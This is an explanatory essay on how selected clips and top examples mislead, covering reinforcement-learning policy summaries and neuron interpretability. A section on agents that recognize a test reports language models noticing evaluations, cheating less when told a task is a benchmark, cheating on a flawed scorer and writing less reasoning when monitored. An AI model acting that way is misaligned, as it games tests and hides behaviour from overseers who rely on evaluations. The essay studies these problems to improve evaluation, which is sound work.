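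Clips chosen by importance can't support a limit on how often an agent fails, however many clips there are. For example, an agent might fail in a fifth of its episodes, always in states where it rates all its actions about equally. Fifty recorded episodes would contain about ten failures, but the five clips with the highest importance scores could show none of them. Those clips would look the same if the agent failed in 1% of episodes or in 40%. The developer could easily fix this by having the program count failures in all 50 episodes and print the count next to the clips. The clips would still show how the agent handles high-stakes moments, and the count would support a limit on its failure rate.

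### Starting from places the agent doesn't normally reach

Frost and colleagues tried to cover the unvisited states. Their method runs the agent, pauses it at a random moment, and lets a second policy steer it somewhere unusual for a fixed number of steps. The original agent then takes over again, and viewers see what it does from there. Steering guarantees that the agent can reach these states, whereas a program that invents starting states may produce impossible ones.

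In the four-room grid world described earlier, Frost and colleagues compared these recordings with randomly chosen ones and with recordings of the agent's lowest-entropy states. Some people had to recognize the agent in a video from a room where it usually failed, and others had to predict whether it would succeed from various starting points.

| What people saw | Chose the right video | People | Predicted success or failure correctly | People |
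|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random recordings | 4% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
| Lowest-entropy states | 15% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
| Unusual starting points | 36% | 10 | 69% | 21 |

The 4% is far below the 33% that guessing would give, so ordinary recordings were worse than no recordings. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere, which would have drawn them to the video of an agent that always succeeded. The unusual starting points removed this false impression, but participants then did only about as well as guessing.

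The results of the second task are even less encouraging. Each of its two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, a person who predicted failure every time would have scored about 75%, more than any group achieved. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the results were mixed and that the setting was unusually favorable, because they could program the second policy by hand to reach every part of the grid. In a complicated environment, the policy would have to learn to do this.

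New starting points also can't cover every change the agent might face. Frost and colleagues don't expect the method to help with places the agent could never reach in training, or with changes in how the whole world responds to its actions. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, the coin is next to the wall at the far right, so every normal starting point is to the left of it. Wherever it starts, an agent that seeks the coin will behave much the same as one that just goes right. To tell them apart, someone has to first suspect that the coin's position matters and then change the level.

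### Asking for a particular kind of clip

ASQ-IT, the system that lets people request clips, relies on the user to have this suspicion and to describe the clip by filling in menus. In Frogger, for example, the agent sometimes moved backwards for no apparent reason. A user could ask for clips in which it moved down even though the road just ahead was free. The highway version allows 30,000 different requests, and the Frogger version allows almost 11 billion.

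The program translates each request into a logical formula that describes a sequence of events, then into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a recording one step at a time. It reads forward to the end of a matching stretch, then backward to find where that stretch began. Amitai and colleagues proved that this always finds a match if the recording contains one. The search itself took about 0.2 seconds on average.

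This guarantee makes an empty result useful. If a search for some fault finds nothing in a library of 3,000 randomly recorded episodes, the table above gives an upper limit of 0.1% on how often the fault occurs, and the user doesn't have to watch any of the episodes. The working version also limits the length of the clips, so it would miss a match outside those limits. But an empty result applies only to the kind of episodes in the library. A search for clips of the CoinRun agent running past the coin would find nothing in its training levels, and the user might take this as proof that the agent never does it.

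People also have to express their question correctly. Amitai and colleagues gave 40 people without technical training about ten minutes of instruction, then asked them to match requests to videos or descriptions in six multiple-choice questions. The researchers excluded two people who finished unusually fast. The rest did better than guessing on all six questions and were right about 90% of the time on four. Nearly all the mistakes came from confusing being behind a car with being in front of one, or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. A user who makes the first mistake while looking for a fault will get clips of the wrong situation, or an empty result that seems reassuring.

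The menus contain only features that an expert chose in advance. In pilot studies, participants who could write freely made requests that were too vague for the program, such as the frog taking its time before jumping on a log. The menus solved that problem, but they limit people to faults the designer could imagine, in situations somebody recorded.

### Searching for failures directly

A search program doesn't need a person to think of the right question. Rupprecht and colleagues, as described in a survey by Milani and colleagues, trained a network to generate new states of a game and then searched for states with a chosen property. A user can search for states where the agent's estimated return is low, for example, and watch what it does there.

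What a search finds depends heavily on its target. A search for states where the agent predicts it will do badly will find dangers that the agent can detect, but will tend to miss positions like KataGo's ring, where the agent predicts it will do well. The program that beat KataGo succeeded because its target was winning the game, regardless of KataGo's predictions. Du and Driggs-Campbell's highway study also suggests that the target matters, since human labels of danger guided the search better than the agent's own scores did.

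Another risk is that generated states may never occur, which is why Frost and colleagues avoided generating them. A developer could reasonably ignore a failure in a picture that the game can't produce. The attack on KataGo doesn't have this problem because every position in it came from legal moves.

A search that finds no failures is only weak evidence that an agent has none, because the result depends on how thorough the search was and which situations it covered. The defended Go programs looked safe against the old attackers, and their weaknesses appeared only when new attackers were trained. A clip of a failure proves that the failure can happen but doesn't show how common it is. A summary could show the clip, describe how the search produced it, and report how many times the same failure occurred in a large set of random episodes. A note such as "Found by search, and seen in 0 of 3,000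 ordinary episodes" would give a viewer a fair idea of both the weakness and its frequency.

### Agents that recognize a test

All these remedies assume that an agent behaves the same way while being recorded as it does afterwards. This may not hold for agents built on language models, which, unlike the CoinRun agent, often have a notion of being watched.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such models before their release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute expected. One result, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), is that in 96% of runs of one pre-release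 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a model can not only consider that it might be in a test but also behave differently because of it. On a task that tempts a model to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%).

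Fable 5.2 also hardly cheated in most of a larger set of similar traps. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that had a flawed scoring system and wasn't built as a trap. Clips from the traps alone would make it look more honest than it is. The work took a few days, the comparison used only one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

Even a small difference between an agent's behavior in tests and in real use can make failure rates estimated from recordings misleading. Suppose an agent never fails when it suspects a test and fails in 20% of runs when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of recorded runs, it will fail in only 0.8% of them, and a set of 50 recordings will have a 67% chance of containing no failures. A viewer who saw no failures in those 50 would put the failure rate below 6%, but it would be 20% in real use, where the agent suspected nothing.

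To correct for this, testers need to know how much the suspicion changes a model's behavior. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems fair, because readers can't tell how far to discount the results without those numbers.

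The other option is to make tests more realistic. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool, built on the open-source testing program Petri, that imitates the conditions in which people use a model. Recordings of real use would be better still, but they are only available once the agent is deployed.

### Who picks the clips

A company that wants to sell an agent has a reason to choose flattering clips, and it could do so even with a bad agent. Suppose an agent fails in 80% of its episodes. If a developer records 50 episodes, there is a 98% chance that at least five will succeed, which is enough for a five-clip summary that shows only genuine successes.

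None of the user studies described so far used a summary made by someone trying to make the agent look good, so they don't measure how well this would work. They do suggest that misleading people this way would be easy. Frost and colleagues misled people badly with random recordings from the one room where the agent did well. In Huang and colleagues' Pong study, seeing the policy move the wrong way in a critical state lowered people's trust far more than any other fault, and a seller can leave such states out of the summary.

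A published selection rule is some protection, but the developer may still control its inputs. HIGHLIGHTS, for example, relies on the agent's Q-values. If a developer multiplies all the Q-values in one state by the same positive number c(s), the best action there stays the same, but the importance becomes

I′(s) = c(s) · I(s).

At the Pac-Man junction, where going up was worth 900 points, multiplying the four Q-values by 0.01 turns them into 9, 8.6, 8.4 and 1. An agent that always takes its highest-valued action still goes up, but the importance falls from 800 to 8, and the scene will probably drop out of the summary. A developer could use a small multiplier for embarrassing states and a large one for impressive states, and so fill the summary with almost any scenes from the agent's games without changing any of its moves.

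An auditor could catch this by comparing the Q-values with the points the agent later earned, since a Q-value of 9 is a poor prediction of 900 points. A buyer without access to the Q-values could ask an independent tester to record the agent and choose the clips. The tester should fix the selection rule and the number of episodes before recording starts, include some clips drawn at random, and report how many of the recorded episodes ended in failure. Otherwise the developer could record several batches and publish the one that looked best.

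## Explaining a neuron by its strongest examples: the same method and the same errors

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also explain things with selected examples. A network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which produces a number, its activation, for every input. To work out what a neuron responds to, researchers run the network on a large collection of real texts or images and look at the inputs with the highest activations. These inputs are called dataset exemplars, and researchers label the neuron with whatever they have in common, such as "ships" if the top ten texts all mention ships.

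The method has the same parts as a policy summary.

| Policy summary | Explanation of a neuron |
|---|---|
| States the agent visited during recording | Inputs in the dataset |
| Importance score | Activation |
| The clips with the highest scores | The inputs with the highest activations |
| Predicting the agent's actions in unshown states | Predicting the neuron's activation on other inputs from its label |

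Ranking examples by a neuron's activation avoids one source of error in policy summarization. Importance scores are usually the agent's own estimates and can be badly wrong, but activations are measured directly, so the ranking is always correct. The dataset can still be unrepresentative, and readers can still generalize wrongly from the top-ranked examples.

### One unit with three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports both problems in an early language model from Google. BERT turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the paper treats each number as a neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event. In the top sentences from a collection of novels, a character took something out of a pocket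 or a briefcase. A label based on only one of these collections would have been clear and consistent but would have failed on the other two.

To find out how common this was, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four collections. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets but in 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. That average probably comes from only a few neurons, because the published counts add up to 25 top-example sets in total.

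The researchers also ranked sentences by random mixtures of the 768 numbers. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of these sets, even though nobody would expect a random mixture to represent a concept. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit has learned that pattern. Top-scoring clips could also show a clear pattern, since similar situations often get similar scores whether or not the score measures anything useful.

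Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's space of possible sentences, so each dataset's highest-scoring sentences come from a different region. Within a region, sentences with similar content lie close together, so those at one extreme tend to resemble each other. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others. BERT did represent some things consistently, but not many. In any one dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose, but only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four datasets.

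One remedy is to use more varied data. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its top examples from a mixture of many datasets and checked that each set of top examples came from at least two of them. The equivalent for an agent would be to record it in several kinds of environment. In CoinRun's training levels the coin is always at the far right, which makes them narrow in the same way as a dataset that contains only questions about songs.

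### Photographs and synthetic images

Researchers can also generate an image from scratch by adjusting it until a unit's activation is as high as possible. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared such images with ordinary photographs, using Inception V1, an early image-recognition network. Participants saw reference images for one unit, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly.

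In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images. Without references, they did little better than guessing. A second experiment with 23 people varied the number of references. People chose correctly 73% of the time with one strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. With synthetic images, the figures were about 64% and 72%. Experts did no better than lay people.

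Borowski and colleagues chose the two photographs in each question from opposite ends of the unit's activation range to measure the best performance that people could achieve. The 92% result is good evidence that real examples help people recognize strong activations, but it doesn't show whether people could predict moderate ones.

### A feature that seems to be about trains

Looking at a unit's moderate activations can completely change the label someone gives it. Suppose a unit in a language model activates on 1,000 passages, which someone ranks by activation and divides into ten equal groups.

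| Group | Passages | About late trains | About other things that are late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest tenth | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Second tenth | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Remaining eight tenths | 800 | 40 | 760 |

The ten strongest passages are all about late trains, so a reader labels the unit "train delays." But only 170 of the 1,000 passages fit this label. The others mention overdue library books, unpaid invoices and pregnancies past their due date. A reader who saw one passage from each tenth of the ranking would see about two on trains and eight on other things, and would probably write "something happening later than planned."

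Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found real cases like this. They studied features, which are units of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reproduce the first network's activity using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers turned to features because many neurons seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs (Anthropic, 2023). Millions of features have too many examples for people to read, so a language model reads them and writes the labels.

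Given only the top examples of one feature, the language model wrote a label about buffers that separate or protect things. Given examples from the whole range, it also mentioned zones, cushions, film buffs and the television character Buffy. Paulo and colleagues then had a language model use each label to guess which passages activated the feature. Its guesses were right 74% of the time with the narrow label and 93% with the broad one.

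For another feature, top examples worked better. They led to a label about food, eating and leftovers that was right 89% of the time. When given examples from the whole range, the language model wrote a vague label about prepositions and articles that was right only 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

Sampling across the range gave better labels on average. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) presents even sampling from all activation levels as the solution, because top examples make labels too narrow and uniform random sampling makes them too broad. In the original results, however, random and even sampling scored very similarly, and even sampling also sometimes produced labels that were too broad.

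### Scoring a label on passages it wasn't written from

Paulo and colleagues call the 74% and 93% detection scores. A language model reads a label and decides whether each passage in a test set activates the feature. In their main comparison, the test set had 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 random passages that don't. In simulation, an older measure, the model predicts how strongly each word activates the feature, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values. In fuzzing, a third measure, the model sees passages with some words highlighted and decides whether those are the words that activated the feature.

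The scores for a single label can differ widely. One label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 90% on fuzzing but 43% on detection. It described the right kind of word but not the contexts in which the feature responded to such words.

The choice of test passages also affects the score. Here are invented results for three labels for the lateness feature. The near misses resemble passages that activate the feature but don't activate it themselves, such as a report that the trains are running on time.

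| Label | Activating passages accepted | Random passages accepted | Accuracy | Near misses accepted | Accuracy with near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train delays | 17 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 58.5% | 0 of 100 | 58.5% |
| Something later than planned | 95 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 96% | 10 of 100 | 92.5% |
| Time and schedules | 100 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 90% | 90 of 100 | 55% |

A test that used only the ten strongest passages would give all three labels a perfect score. Adding passages with moderate activations lowers the narrow label's score, but the vague label still scores well until the test also includes near misses. Random passages are too easy to reject because few of them relate to the feature.

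Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite earlier findings that many labels can't distinguish a feature from similar ones. They suggest taking near misses from passages that activate similar features, but their main tests used random passages. Even on this easier test, the typical label had a detection score of about 74%, compared with 51% for a label from a different feature.

A balanced test set also makes labels look more reliable than they would be in practice. Suppose the lateness feature activates on one passage in 1,000. In 100,000 ordinary passages, the second label would match 95 of the 100 that activate the feature, but also 3% of the other 99,900, or nearly 3,000. Only about 3% of the passages it matched would activate the feature.

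### Are neurons simpler than they looked?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers believed. A neuron has two poles, its positive and negative activations. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

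Some neurons that seemed to mix unrelated concepts may have been mislabeled. A famous neuron in Inception V1 responded to both cats and cars, and researchers took it as evidence of such mixing. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that it responds to a V shape they share. On this reading, the top examples were genuine, but people described them by the wrong feature, as did the participants who thought that a color-following agent was heading for the center of the screen.

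If Cammarata is right, a label based on a neuron's top examples will usually be too narrow rather than completely wrong. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to things such as other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that whether this counts as one job depends on how far down the ranking one looks. In small samples, looking only at strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but this is a looser standard than having one main job.

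The argument for focusing on strong activations is that the model depends on them most. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Their labels also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate on a passage. But the comparison was with random text, which made the test easier, and they describe some neurons as genuinely mixed.

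Other models seem to rely more on weaker activations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% limit. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons for each word or word fragment, compared with 7.8% in the Qwen experiment. It also needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest Gemma 3 model. A label that covers only the strongest activations would leave out more of what matters in Gemma than in Qwen.

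These findings don't overturn the BERT result, because the 768 numbers were the model's final representation of a sentence, whereas the Goodfire neurons are in the layers that do part of the processing. The dependence on data could still be a problem. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate how a model will behave in unexpected situations, so it matters which prompts researchers use.

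Critics quoted in the news report go further. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. But there was already other evidence in favor of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's processing about as compactly as learned features do.

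A reader could also describe a neuron's top examples accurately and still not know what the neuron does. In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, one neuron in a Llama model pushed the output towards "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activated this neuron did not mention John.

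Top examples are still useful when combined with other evidence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers chose neurons by their top passages, automated descriptions and effects on the output, and used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples.

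### Showing what the examples leave out

Another remedy is to show people the exceptions. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, select two kinds of example from a dataset. Prototypes are typical cases, and criticisms are cases that the prototypes represent badly. To find criticisms, one can compare how common a kind of case is in the data with how common it is among the prototypes:

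w(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(x, zⱼ)

Here k measures the similarity of two cases, the xᵢ are the n cases in the dataset, and the zⱼ are the m prototypes. The cases where w is furthest from zero make the best criticisms.

Suppose that a car spends 75% of its recorded time on open roads, 15% at junctions and 10% in roadworks. For simplicity, let k be 1 for two situations of the same kind and 0 otherwise. With five prototypes, the closest match to these proportions is four clips of open roads and one of a junction. The value of w is then 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05 for open roads, 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 for junctions and 0.10 − 0 = 0.10 for roadworks. The criticism would therefore be a clip of roadworks, which viewers would see as an exception and not as typical driving.

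In a small pilot study by Kim and colleagues, participants did best when they had both prototypes and criticisms, according to a reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper. This fits the Frogger study, in which a mixture of frequent and infrequent situations worked better overall than either kind alone. But criticisms, like other clips, can come only from what was recorded.

### Remedies that could carry over to policy summaries

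Researchers have already used some of these remedies on policy summaries. Lage and colleagues scored summaries by how well people and simulated viewers predicted actions in unshown states, which is the counterpart of a detection score. Lee, Admoni and Simmons's program picks counterfactual examples that contradict what a viewer probably believes, so these examples resemble criticisms. The closest match to near misses came from the ASQ-IT participant who wanted to see other lanes as well as the one with the suspected fault.

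Many of the experiments include random clips, but nearly always as an alternative to the selected clips rather than an addition to them. None of the user studies described earlier sampled clips evenly across the range of importance scores. A program could easily do this by ranking all the recorded states, dividing them into five equal groups and showing one clip from each. The labeling research suggests that viewers would then form a less dramatic and more accurate idea of the agent. But a varied set of clips could also hide a pattern that the top five would have made obvious, as happened with the food feature.

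Developers could also routinely test summaries on held-out states. They could show a summary to a few people, ask them to predict the agent's actions in states from every level of importance, and publish the results for each level. The test should include similar states in which the agent acts differently, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road and one waiting at the curb. A viewer who has learned only that the car brakes near people would wrongly predict that it brakes for the pedestrian at the curb.

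### Changing something inside the network

Researchers can check a neuron's label by changing the neuron's activation and seeing how the output changes. Tigges and colleagues switched neurons off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced the missing activations with values predicted from the labels. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the repairable damage. A label could fit the top examples perfectly and still fail this test if the values predicted from it were wrong.

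Paulo and colleagues developed a similar test for features whose role is clearer from their effects than from what activates them. One feature made a model produce words about reputation but had no simple pattern in its inputs, and its detection score was only 60%. Their intervention score is

S = E[log P(label | altered text) − log P(label | ordinary text)],

where the altered text is what the model writes while someone artificially changes the feature's activation. P is the probability that a second model gives to the label after reading the text. If the label is ten times as likely after the altered text, it scores about 2.3, using natural logarithms. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that seem meaningless from their examples do have an effect that people can describe.

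A summary of behavior offers no such test, because it contains no information about the mechanism. Every clip of the CoinRun agent in training fits both "get the coin" and "go right." If researchers found a neuron in the agent that responded to coins, they could switch it off in an ordinary training level, without moving the coin. If the agent still ran to the right-hand end, that would be some evidence that it wasn't following the coin.

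This kind of evidence may become more important for language models. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that reading what models write may reveal fewer problems in future, because more of their thinking may happen internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Switching off one neuron can also mislead. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. The CoinRun agent might have several neurons that respond to coins, and it could still find the coin with one of them switched off. The result also depends on which levels researchers use. A neuron that made the agent turn back for a coin it had passed would seem to do nothing in levels where the coin is always at the far right.
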